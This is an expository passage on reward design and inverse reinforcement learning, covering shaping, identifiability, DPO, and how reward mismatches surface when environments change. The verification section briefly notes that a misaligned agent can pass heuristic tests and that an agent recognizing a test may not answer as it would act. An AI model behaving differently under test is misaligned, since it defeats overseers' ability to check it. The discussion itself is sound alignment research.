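If the designer uses the user's own best values as the potential, as in Klassen's example, each action's expected reward is minus its loss. An agent with this reward doesn't need to plan, because the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best in the long run. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) studies algorithms that work toward such a reward. They keep the policy of taking the highest immediate reward and adjust the reward until that policy is optimal,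 whereas most learning algorithms hold the reward fixed and improve the policy. According to Baroncini and colleagues, one earlier method of this type needs no more data than Q-learning does under its best known guarantees, and can run fully in parallel.

### Changes that keep only the best policies

A user whose agent always finds an optimal policy doesn't need it to rank the inferior ones correctly. For this case, Skalse and colleagues prove that an agent's reward R′ has the same optimal policies as the user's utility exactly when there is some function Ψ of states such that, for every state s and action a,

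Σ τ(s′ | s, a) · [R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is one of the user's optimal actions in s. They call a change of this kind an optimality-preserving transformation.

The left side is the value the agent expects from taking action a if each next state s′ is worth Ψ(s′). The condition means that no action gives more than Ψ(s), and that the user's best actions are the ones that give exactly Ψ(s). The highest value of any action in s is therefore Ψ(s), so Ψ satisfies the agent's Bellman equation. The only solution to that equation is the agent's optimal value function, so Ψ must be that function. The agent's best actions are then the ones that give Ψ(s), which by the condition are also the user's best actions. Conversely, if the user and the agent have the same best actions, the agent's optimal value function satisfies the condition.

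Since Ψ can be any function, the theorem also shows how to build rewards. A designer picks a value for each state, gives the user's best actions the expected reward that produces that value, and gives every other action less than the reward that would produce it. In the original three-state environment, let Ψ(s0) = 7, Ψ(s1) = −4 and Ψ(s2) = 0. The step from s1 to s2 must then give −4, and the first step of the detour must give 10.6, because 10.6 + 0.9 × (−4) = 7. The direct route can give anything below 7, such as 6. The agent takes the detour, as the user would like, even though the user values these three steps at 1.2, 0 and 1.

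The equality rule can fail in two ways that hurt the user. If an action that is bad for the user also reaches equality, it ties for best and the agent may take it. The all-zero reward is the extreme case, since with Ψ = 0 every action reaches equality. If no action in a state reaches equality, Ψ is only an upper limit on the agent's values, and the inequality excludes almost nothing. With γ = 0.9 and Ψ = 100 everywhere, any reward function with all rewards below 10 satisfies the inequality, including those that would make the agent do the opposite of what the user wants.

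A third departure from the rule is harmless. If the user has two equally good actions and only one of them reaches equality, every policy that is optimal for the agent is still optimal for the user.

The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the agent's loss from a single mistake, measured by its own reward. Both theorems can therefore be restated in terms of these losses and Ψ, which the designer can choose freely in either case. To preserve the whole ordering, the agent's losses must equal the user's losses multiplied by one common factor. To preserve only the optimal policies, the agent's losses can be any numbers that are 0 for the user's best actions and positive for the rest. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) similarly builds rewards for a known deterministic policy from one arbitrary number and |A| − 1 further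 numbers for each state.

This makes the second class much larger. If we ignore redistribution, a reward in the grid consists of 400 expected rewards. The rewards that preserve the whole ordering form a set with 101 dimensions, 100 from shaping and one from scaling. If the user has a single best move in every square, the rewards that preserve the optimal policy form a set with the full 400 dimensions, 100 from Ψ and 300 from the losses. Each tie between best moves removes one dimension, because the agent's reward must reproduce the tie exactly.

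### An agent that values only conformity

The simplest choice is to set Ψ to 0 everywhere and every positive loss to 1. The agent then gets 0 whenever it takes one of the user's best actions and −1 whenever it takes any other action. It can get the maximum return of 0 only by always taking one of the user's best actions, so its optimal policies are exactly the user's. In the three-state environment, it gets −1 for going directly and 0 for everything else, so it takes the detour.

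This agent behaves perfectly, but its reward specifies only which action is best in each state, not what that action achieves or how much depends on it. Another user might prefer the same detour because the direct route leads to a disaster worth −1,000. The conformity-only reward is the same for both users, so under it, causing the disaster is exactly as bad as giving up 0.08.

A designer could write down a reward for taking the best action in every state only by already knowing those actions, so this reward matters only as a limiting case. Even if an agent behaves perfectly in one environment, its behavior there does not show that it values any of the outcomes the user cares about.

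In the three-state environment, the conformity-only reward even ranks all policies as the user does. It is the shaped reward from Klassen's example multiplied by 12.5, which turns the −0.08 for the direct step into −1. With a single choice between two routes, the only loss comes from taking the worse route, and scaling the reward can give that loss any positive size. Behavior can depend only on which route is better. The two classes therefore coincide here, and they can differ only if there is at least one more action.

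### Three actions in one state

Suppose there is one state and three actions, A, B and C, each of which leads back to that state. The agent chooses an action at every step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Action | User's utility | Agent's reward | User's loss | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The user and the agent both prefer A, so they have the same optimal policy. The agent's reward satisfies the inequality with Ψ = 30, the value of receiving 3 at every step, because A reaches 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, while B reaches 28 and C reaches 29. But the agent's losses are not proportional to the user's, so the user and the agent rank some policies differently.

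With only one state, shaping adds the same constant to all three rewards. So the rewards that preserve the whole ordering of policies have the form 3a + b, 2a + b and a + b with a positive, such as 7, 5 and 3. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found the same family for preferences between lotteries, for a similar reason. A policy can mix actions at random, so ranking the three actions correctly is not enough. If the agent's rewards were 3, 2.5 and 1, it would rank A, B and C in the same order as the user. But the user is indifferent between always taking B and tossing a coin between A and C, since both average 2. The agent would prefer always taking B, which gives it 2.5, while the coin toss still averages 2.

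As long as the agent with rewards 3, 1 and 2 can take A and always does, the user cannot tell it from an agent with the user's own values. The next table shows what the user gets per step, on average, when the agent cannot take A or sometimes takes another action.

| Situation | Agent with the user's values | Agent with 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always takes A | 3 | 3 |
| A is unavailable | 2 | 1 |
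| The agent misses A one time in ten and takes its second choice | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| The agent chooses at random but favors higher values | 2.58 | 2.42 |

When A is unavailable, the agent takes C, the worst action for the user. If it ranked all policies as the user does, it would instead pick the best policy that never takes A, because the ranking already includes those policies. The same holds for any other limit on which policies the agent can carry out, provided that the remaining actions have the same effects as before.

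The last row describes a Boltzmann-rational agent, a common model of someone who usually but not always chooses well. It takes each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of the action's Q-value times a constant, here 1. An agent with the user's values takes A 67 percent of the time, B 24 percent and C 9 percent. An agent with rewards 3, 1 and 2 takes A just as often, but takes B 9 percent of the time and C 24 percent.

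Learning can also make the user worse off. If the agent starts out always taking B and then discovers C, its reward rises from 1 to 2 while the user's utility falls from 2 to 1. Skalse and Abate cite a 2022 result that whenever the agent's reward and the user's utility order policies differently, and neither values all policies equally, some change of policy raises the agent's expected return and lowers the user's.

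The same is true of the conformity-only reward. In this environment it is 0 for A and −1 for both B and C. An agent that always takes B gets −1 per step. If it switches to taking A one time in ten and C the rest of the time, its average reward rises to −0.9, but the user's average utility falls from 2 to 1.2.

Two rewards can rank every policy the same way and still make an imperfect agent behave differently. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and successor redistribution are the only changes to a reward that leave a Boltzmann-rational agent's behavior exactly as it was. Scaling the reward preserves the ranking but changes the behavior. If a designer doubles the user's values to 6, 4 and 2, the agent takes A 87 percent of the time instead of 67, and the user's average rises from 2.58 to 2.85. Halving the values would make the agent choose A less often. An agent whose mistakes become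 rarer as the stakes rise therefore serves the user better when its rewards are larger.

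## What behavior can and cannot reveal about the reward

If several rewards lead to the same behavior, nobody can tell from that behavior alone which one the agent has. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behavior to find the rewards that could explain it. Designers use it to learn a user's utility from the user's choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its route recommendations improved by 16 to 24 percent. An auditor could use the same methods to infer what an agent is maximizing.

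With limited data, some uncertainty is inevitable. Identifiability theorems concern the uncertainty that remains even with unlimited data.

### An agent that always chooses best

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with an observer who knows the environment and an agent's whole optimal policy, and asked which rewards make that policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the current state, every action in that state earns the same immediate reward, so an action is optimal exactly when no other action leads to next states with a higher expected value. The lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh) derive the condition this way. The condition gives one linear inequality for each alternative action in each state, or 300 for a grid of 100 squares with four moves.

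The all-zero reward satisfies all of them, so it is always a possible answer, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

In the three-state environment, let d be the agent's reward for the direct route, and r₁ and r₂ its rewards for the two steps of the detour. An observer who always sees the agent take the detour learns only that

r₁ + 0.9r₂ ≥ d.

The user's utility fits, since 0 + 1.08 ≥ 1. A reward of 0 on every step also fits, as does a reward of −1,000 for the direct route and 0 for the rest. If the observer also knows that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time, the inequality becomes strict. This rules out the all-zero reward but leaves every reward that makes the detour strictly better.

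An observer who sees only the paths the agent takes, and not its whole policy, learns even less about its reward. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in states the agent never visits could then be almost anything, as long as they aren't so high that the agent should have gone there.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the candidate reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. If an observer applies a rule like this to the detour and allows rewards between −2 and 2, the rule assigns 2 to each step of the detour and −2 to the direct route, so the detour wins by a margin of 5.8. If the agent's reward is the user's utility, the true margin is 0.08. An agent trained on the inferred reward would still take the detour, but the size of the margin comes from the rule, not from the observed behavior.

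### An agent that errs less when errors cost more

An agent's mistakes can reveal much more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximizes its expected return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. At each step the bonus is λ times the entropy of its choice, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is 0 for a certain choice and about 0.69 for a fair coin toss. The best policy for such an agent is

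π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ), with V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / λ).

Here Q and V include the future bonuses. Better actions are more likely, and the agent takes the best one more often as λ gets smaller. The Boltzmann-rational agent follows a similar rule but computes its Q-values as if it would make no mistakes later.

Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + λ log π(a | s). But Q(s, a) is also the expected immediate reward f(s, a) plus the discounted value of what follows. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the reward gives

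f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

An observer who watches for long enough learns the policy π and the transition rule τ. Cao and colleagues assume that λ and γ are also known, so only V is unknown. They prove that *any* function v of states can serve as V, and that each choice yields exactly one reward consistent with π.

We can check this by putting any function v into the formula. Under the resulting reward, the value of action a in state s is v(s) + λ log π(a | s). Dividing this by λ, exponentiating and summing over the actions gives exp(v(s)/λ), because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the agent's values. That equation has only one solution, so v is the agent's value function under the new reward, and the agent's policy is π.

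Suppose the agent in the three-state environment has the user's utility as its reward, with λ = 0.1. It takes the detour 69 percent of the time. The next table shows three of the rewards consistent with this behavior, with v(s2) = 0 because s2 is terminal.

| Step | v(s0) = 1.117, v(s1) = 1.2 | v(s0) = 0, v(s1) = 0 | v(s0) = 0, v(s1) = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 → s2 | 1 | −0.117 | −0.117 |
| s0 → s1 | 0 | −0.037 | −4.537 |
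| s1 → s2 | 1.2 | 0 | 5 |
| **Lead of the detour** | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The first column is the user's utility. The observer can't distinguish it from the other columns, but they all give the detour a lead of exactly 0.08. An agent that always took the detour would not have revealed that lead. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because it would make this agent choose each option at s0 with equal probability. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and colleagues (2021) object to the common use of constant rewards as proof that the reward is never identifiable, because constant rewards can't explain the behavior of agents like this one.

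In Cao and colleagues' formula, the terms v(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) v(s′) are potential-based shaping with Φ = −v. This agent's choices therefore determine its reward up to shaping and, if the reward can depend on the next state, successor redistribution. The same is true of a Boltzmann-rational agent.

The second column of the table is λ times the logarithm of the policy, which an observer can calculate without knowing any reward. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that this "pseudo-reward" gives the correct difference in expected return between any two policies. A policy that takes the detour with probability p has an expected return of −0.117 + 0.08p under the pseudo-reward and 1 + 0.08p under the user's utility. The regret is 0.08(1 − p) in both cases, so the observer can calculate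 how much expected return a mistake loses in this environment without learning what the agent values.

Real observers have a limited number of demonstrations. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. They measure each error by its effect on the fit to behavior. An error that leaves behavior unchanged counts as 0 on this measure, and more demonstrations won't remove it.

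### The same problem in economics

Economists reached this result first. In 1987 John Rust modeled how a bus company decides when to replace an engine. The decision-maker in his model always picks the best option but considers circumstances the economist can't see, so its choices look partly random. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that if these hidden influences follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an agent with an entropy bonus. No amount of data on the choices can therefore show whether the agent likes being unpredictable or has reasons that nobody else sees.

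Kang writes that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that rewards producing the same choice probabilities in Rust's model differ only by a potential. They also showed that if the observer knows the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, the choice probabilities determine the rewards of all the other actions. For the bus company, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose price the economist can look up.

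When no such price exists, economists often set the anchor's reward to 0. In the three-state environment, suppose the observer assigns a reward of 0 to both the direct route and the step from s1 to s2. The calculation then gives 0.08 for the first step of the detour. These rewards predict the agent's behavior perfectly, but wrongly imply that the agent values starting the detour and is indifferent to the step from s1 to s2. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) instead use a least-squares criterion to choose one reward. They state that this selects a representative of the rewards that fit the behavior and does not remove the ambiguity.

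### What other kinds of data leave open

An observer can ask people to compare trajectories, or courses of events, instead of watching behavior. Skalse and colleagues work out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward in a fixed environment. In the table, "noisy" means that people make Boltzmann errors. They usually prefer the trajectory with the higher return, but they choose wrongly more often when the returns are close.

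| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| Noisy demonstrations in every state | Shaping and successor redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Changes on impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; changes on unreachable steps |
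| Noiseless comparisons of parts of trajectories | At least positive scaling and changes on impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least positive scaling, shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and changes on unreachable steps |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Positive scaling, shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and changes on unreachable steps |

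Direct comparisons of outcomes can reveal differences between the agent's reward and the user's utility that behavior does not. On the slippery road, successor redistribution made the agent dislike slipping, even though the user slightly preferred slipping to arriving. No choice of route would reveal this difference, but asking directly about slipping and arriving would.

Comparisons of short parts of a trajectory reveal the most about the reward, because a person can compare a single step with an empty trajectory. The empty trajectory's return is 0, so the answers measure that step's reward directly.

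Oddly, noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. Someone who never errs prefers the detour every time, whether its return is 1.08 or 100. With Boltzmann errors, the probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G_A − G_B))),

where β says how reliable the person is. With β = 10, a lead of 0.08 makes the person choose the detour 69 percent of the time, and a lead of 1 more than 99.99 percent of the time. An observer who knows β can therefore turn the frequency back into the lead: log(0.69/0.31)/10 ≈ 0.08.

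Strength of preference matters when an agent weighs a sure outcome against a gamble. In the three-action example, values of 3, 2 and 1 give the same ranking as 3, 2.5 and 1, but the middle outcome is better than a coin toss between the other two only in the second case. Noiseless comparisons of the three outcomes can't distinguish these cases. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment, but that noiseless comparisons are not.

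Whether noise helps identify the reward depends on its form. If a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten whatever the stakes, their answers reveal only the ranking of the outcomes. An observer who assumed Boltzmann errors with β = 10 would infer that the better outcome in every pair leads by 0.22 in reward. With three outcomes, these leads would be inconsistent, because the best should then lead the worst by 0.44. Demonstrations have the same weakness. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) find in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their conditions for identifying a reward hold for many kinds of smooth randomness, but not for an agent that takes the best action except for a fixed share of random errors.

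### Rewards in language-model training

When language-model developers train on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, they commonly assume Boltzmann errors. Under this assumption, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding any function f(x) of the prompt x to the reward r(x, y) of each answer y therefore leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. For example, the predicted probability that people choose the first answer is 73 percent whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 6 and 5.

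Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made this ambiguity the basis of a training method. Their language model maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model π_ref. The best policy under this objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

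r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it affects neither the comparisons nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class of rewards r(x, y) + f(x) contains exactly one reward without this term, provided the reference model gives every answer a positive probability. A developer can therefore fit the language model to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

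This is a one-step version of Cao and colleagues' formula. There is no next state to value after a complete answer, so only the free function of the current state, f(x), remains. Differences in fitted reward are therefore meaningful only between answers to the same prompt. If a fitted reward gives 6 to an answer about medicine and 1 to a poem, people do not necessarily value the medical answer more. The free function is harmless as long as the model's answers do not affect which prompts it receives. If they do, f(x) becomes a bonus for reaching certain prompts, and a later deduction may not cancel it.

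### When the agent's rationality is unknown

So far the observer has known either that the agent maximizes its reward perfectly or what form its errors take. People's mistakes aren't consistent random noise, because they forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge risks. An observer who wants to infer their values therefore has to work out which of their actions were mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behavior can't settle this. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a procedure that turns any reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy p(R), and many pairs produce the same one. An agent that always takes the detour may be:

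- perfectly maximizing the user's utility;
- perfectly minimizing the negative of the user's utility;
- following a fixed habit that has nothing to do with its reward, which could then be anything.

An agent that perfectly maximizes R always picks the same actions as one that perfectly minimizes −R, so behavior alone can't show which of these opposite rewards an agent has. Every action it takes is the best available if its reward is R but the worst available if its reward is −R. Watching it in more environments doesn't help, because the two kinds of agent act the same under every transition rule and discount factor.

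Preferring the simplest explanation gives the observer little reason to reject the second description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning a maximizer of R into a minimizer of −R takes only two changes of sign, so the two programs have almost the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that several useless explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. One is a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Another is a perfect maximizer of a reward for doing whatever the agent does, much like the conformity-only reward. A true account of all a person's values and weaknesses is probably longer than these.

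The observer therefore needs assumptions that behavior doesn't supply. The observer might assume that people usually know what they want, or that regret is a sign of a mistake. The observer may know an artificial agent's planner from its design. If a program searches for the action with the highest predicted reward, an engineer can see that in its code and rule out a planner that minimizes reward. Without such knowledge, the theorems about demonstrations and comparisons don't apply.

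### Watching the agent in more than one environment

If the observer knows how the agent plans, a second environment can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. In a single environment, an action may be attractive because of its immediate reward or because of what comes later. Changing how much the future counts in the second environment distinguishes these two explanations.

Suppose that a second agent in the three-state environment has the same reward and the same λ, but a discount factor of 0.5. It takes the detour only 1.8 percent of the time. From the two sets of choices, the observer can calculate the lead of the detour in each case:

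- r₁ + 0.9r₂ − d = 0.08
- r₁ + 0.5r₂ − d = −0.4

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4r₂ = 0.48, so r₂ = 1.2, the correct reward for the step from s1 to s2. Therefore, r₁ − d = −1.

Cao and colleagues prove a general theorem. Let the two environments have transition rules τ and τ̃ and discount factors γ and γ̃. The pair of environments is "value-distinguishing" if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ τ̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

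can hold for all states and actions only when w or w̃ is constant. In that case, the two policies determine the reward up to adding one constant on every step. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping: the reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second change it in the same way.

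The three-state environment fails this test. The agent never returns to s0, so adding the same amount to the rewards for both choices there doesn't change its behavior under either discount factor. The observer therefore learns r₁ − d but not r₁ or d. If the agent can return from s1 to s0, its choices at s1 also depend on what it can gain at s0. Its behavior under the two discount factors then determines every reward, without even an unknown additive constant, because the reward in the terminal state is 0 by definition.

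The condition usually holds if the actions have varied enough effects. In the grid, it consists of 400 equations with only 200 unknowns. But the environments must also differ enough for accurate measurement. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.001 in the difference between the two leads produces an error of 0.0025 in r₂. With 0.9 and 0.89, the error in r₂ rises to 0.1. The theorem also assumes that rewards depend only on the state and action. If they also depend on the next state, a new transition rule changes the expected rewards, so the observer can no longer treat them as the same in both environments.

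A deadline has a similar effect to a change of discount factor. On the last step before it, the agent has no later rewards to consider, and on the step before that it has only one. Kim and colleagues used this to identify rewards that stay the same over time in deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to stochastic ones. In one simple case, the environment is deterministic, and the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every state within k steps. A deadline at least k + 1 steps away then determines the reward up to a constant.

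Assuming that the reward depends only on the current state also narrows the possibilities, but behavior may still not identify the reward. On a chessboard where every move leads to a neighboring square, the agent alternates between black and white. Adding 1 to the reward on black squares and subtracting 1/γ on white ones affects none of its choices, because the changes cancel in pairs. If the agent can also stay where it is, they no longer cancel. Cao and colleagues prove that, in environments without chance, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

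Kang examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method that relies on this assumption. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's steps from an imitator's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. According to Kang, the split is correct only if the reward depends on states alone, actions have deterministic results, the states are suitably linked and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity from shaping returns.

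In games, the other players are part of an agent's environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who announces a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as a ranger and a poacher. Suppose the ranger guards a site half the time. A poacher who gets 2 when the site is unguarded and 0 when it is guarded gets 1 on average, the same as a poacher who gets 1 either way. The two behave identically, so the ranger can't learn whether guarding the site all the time would keep the poacher away. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no number of observations under one fixed policy is enough to find a good policy for the leader.

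The method varies the leader's policy, choosing the policies that will reveal most about the follower. After K interactions, the leader's loss is roughly proportional to 1/√K, which is nearly the best possible rate. The proof assumes that the follower's errors have a known form and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features. The guarantee may also require a very long initial phase. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method did about as well as the alternatives or better, even though some of them could observe players already in equilibrium.

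### Verifying alignment with a few questions

A user can check an agent without knowing its exact reward, as long as they can establish that every policy optimal for the agent is also optimal for the user. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) defines alignment this way and looks for the shortest test that establishes it. The paper assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and that its reward is a weighted sum of the same known features as the user's utility.

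For example, suppose a delivery robot's routes differ only in the time they save and the damage they avoid.

| Route | Time saved | Damage avoided | Utility with weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The user prefers B. If the robot's weights are a and b, it prefers B to A when 2b > a, and B to C when 2a > b. Adding the two inequalities gives a + b > 0, which means the robot also prefers B to D, so the tester can skip the question about D. Brown and colleagues remove redundant questions in the same way for whole policies, so a short test can cover a large environment.

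Brown and colleagues prove that exact tests of alignment are possible if the tester can ask for the agent's weights, its rewards in particular states, its values for states and actions, or its preferences between trajectories. If the tester can only watch which actions the agent takes, they offer heuristics, such as testing the agent in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the user's utility. A misaligned agent can pass these heuristic tests. They tried their tests in grid environments and a driving simulation, including cases where the user can't write down a utility function and the tester has to infer it from the user's preferences.

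They also prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. One possible approach uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. Suppose the user and the agent agree on the best and worst outcomes. A tester could build one environment where the agent chooses between each remaining outcome and a lottery over those two that is slightly better for the user, and another where each lottery is slightly worse than the outcome. If the agent always takes the lottery in the first environment and never in the second, its utility for every outcome must be close to the user's. Two environments are enough for any number of outcomes, but the agent has to make a choice about each outcome.

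All these guarantees depend on the list of features being complete. If the robot also cares about its battery, and routes A, B and C use the same amount of charge, it can answer both questions correctly and still choose D because D passes a charging station. The tests also rely on the agent answering as it would act, which an agent that can recognize a test may not do.

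## When the environment or the discount factor changes

People often infer a reward to predict what someone would do in a new situation. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past behavior didn't show how people would respond to a cut. In 2022 Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what car owners want and calculated how they would act under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gasoline would benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such a prediction requires a reward that is still correct after the change, but even a reward that explains present behavior perfectly may not meet that requirement.

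An agent's reward can differ from the user's utility and still lead to the same behavior in one environment. If the environment or the discount factor then changes, the two may lead to different behavior, depending on how they differ and on what changes.

| How the agent's reward differs | New transition rule | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Still agree | Still agree |
| Potential-based shaping | Still agree | May disagree |
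| Successor redistribution | May disagree | Still agree |
| Other optimality-preserving changes | May disagree | May disagree |

Successor redistribution still preserves the agreement in behavior when the discount factor changes, because it leaves each action's expected reward the same and the Q-values depend on the reward only through that expectation. Skalse and Abate point out that, for a fixed discount factor, scaling and shaping preserve the agreement even in environments where the next state depends on the whole past.

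### A slightly different discount factor

In the three-state environment, shaping with Φ(s1) = −10 gives the agent a reward of −9 for moving from s0 to s1 and 11.2 for moving from s1 to s2. At γ = 0.9, this shaping does not change the agent's behavior. Suppose γ then falls to 0.89 for both the user and the agent.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, user and agent | 1 | 1 |
| Detour, user | 1.08 | 0.89 × 1.2 = 1.068 |
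| Detour, agent | 1.08 | −9 + 0.89 × 11.2 = 0.968 |

The user still prefers the detour, but the agent now goes directly. On the detour, shaping subtracts 9 from the agent's reward on the first step and adds 10 on the second. These cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, since the 10 is discounted to 9. At 0.89, the 10 is discounted to 8.9, so shaping lowers the agent's return from the detour by 0.1.

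In general, if the designer computes the shaping terms with γ1 and the agent discounts with γ2, the value of the detour is off by

γ1Φ(s1) − γ2Φ(s1) = (γ1 − γ2)Φ(s1).

Φ(s1) can be any number, so for any change in γ, however small, a large enough potential can make the agent choose wrongly. At γ = 0.899, the user prefers the detour by 0.0788, and a potential of −79 reverses the agent's choice. At γ = 0.8999, it takes a potential of −799. If γ rises, a large positive potential has the same effect.

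Over many steps, the errors add up. When the discount factor changes from γ1 to γ2, the agent behaves as if it received an extra (γ1 − γ2)Φ(s′) each time it entered a state s′, so if γ falls, it favors states with high potential. Suppose the agent is one step from a goal worth 0.5 to the user, in a state with potential 10 where it can also wait. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever gives the agent −1 per step, or −10 in total, and finishing gives 0.5 − 10 = −9.5, so it finishes. At γ = 0.89, waiting forever gives −1/0.11, or about −9.09, which is better than the −9.5 from finishing, so the agent never finishes.

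A designer who knows the potential can recompute the shaping terms with the new γ, but someone who inferred the reward from behavior can't, because the behavior doesn't show which part of the reward is shaping.

### A grid that stops being slippery

Skalse and Abate use a grid that wraps around at its edges to show how successor redistribution fails. The agent chooses to go up, down, left or right. The ground is slippery, so the agent moves in the chosen direction or along one of the two neighboring diagonals, each with probability 1/3. The next table gives one pair of rewards that fits their example.

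| Actual move | User's utility | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |

Choosing "right" is worth (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 to the user and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 to the agent. Choosing "left" is worth −1 to both, and the other two choices are worth 0 to both. The user and the agent therefore rank all policies the same way, and the agent always chooses "right".

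If the ground dries and every move becomes exact, "right" is worth 1 to the user and −1 to the agent, and "left" is the reverse. The agent now goes left forever. With γ = 0.9, the user gets −10, the worst possible result in this grid, instead of 10.

A much smaller change can be enough if the rewards are more extreme. Suppose the agent gets −101 for moving straight right and 52 for moving along either diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery ground, "right" is still worth (−101 + 52 + 52)/3 = 1. If the chance of moving straight rises from 33.3 to 34 percent, "right" is worth 0.34 × (−101) + 0.66 × 52 = −0.02 and "left" is worth 0.02, so the agent chooses "left" instead.

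### The transfer theorems

Skalse and Abate generalize these two examples to inferred rewards. Suppose an observer has unlimited data from one environment but can't use it to distinguish rewards that differ only by successor redistribution. If the transition rule then changes in even one state, the observer can't be sure that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. The same is true if the observer can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and the discount factor changes, unless the agent's choices never affect where it goes. Such an agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Both theorems apply to observations of optimal agents, Boltzmann-rational agents and agents with an entropy bonus.

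Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (the rewards rank all policies the same way) to 1 (the rewards rank them in exactly the opposite order). Any observed behavior fits pairs of rewards whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1, so the possible error is about as large as the scale allows.

Skalse and colleagues prove a related result that explains why redistribution restricts expected rewards so little once the transition rule changes. If an action's possible results have different probabilities under the old and new rules, then for any number, some redistribution under the old rule makes that number the action's expected reward under the new rule.

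On the slippery road, for example, the agent slips one time in ten, and the direct step has an expected utility of 0.9. Suppose repairs halve the chance of slipping to 0.05. To make the step worth 2 to the agent after the repairs, we need a reward x for arriving and a reward y for slipping that satisfy

- 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9 before the repairs;
- 0.95x + 0.05y = 2 after them.

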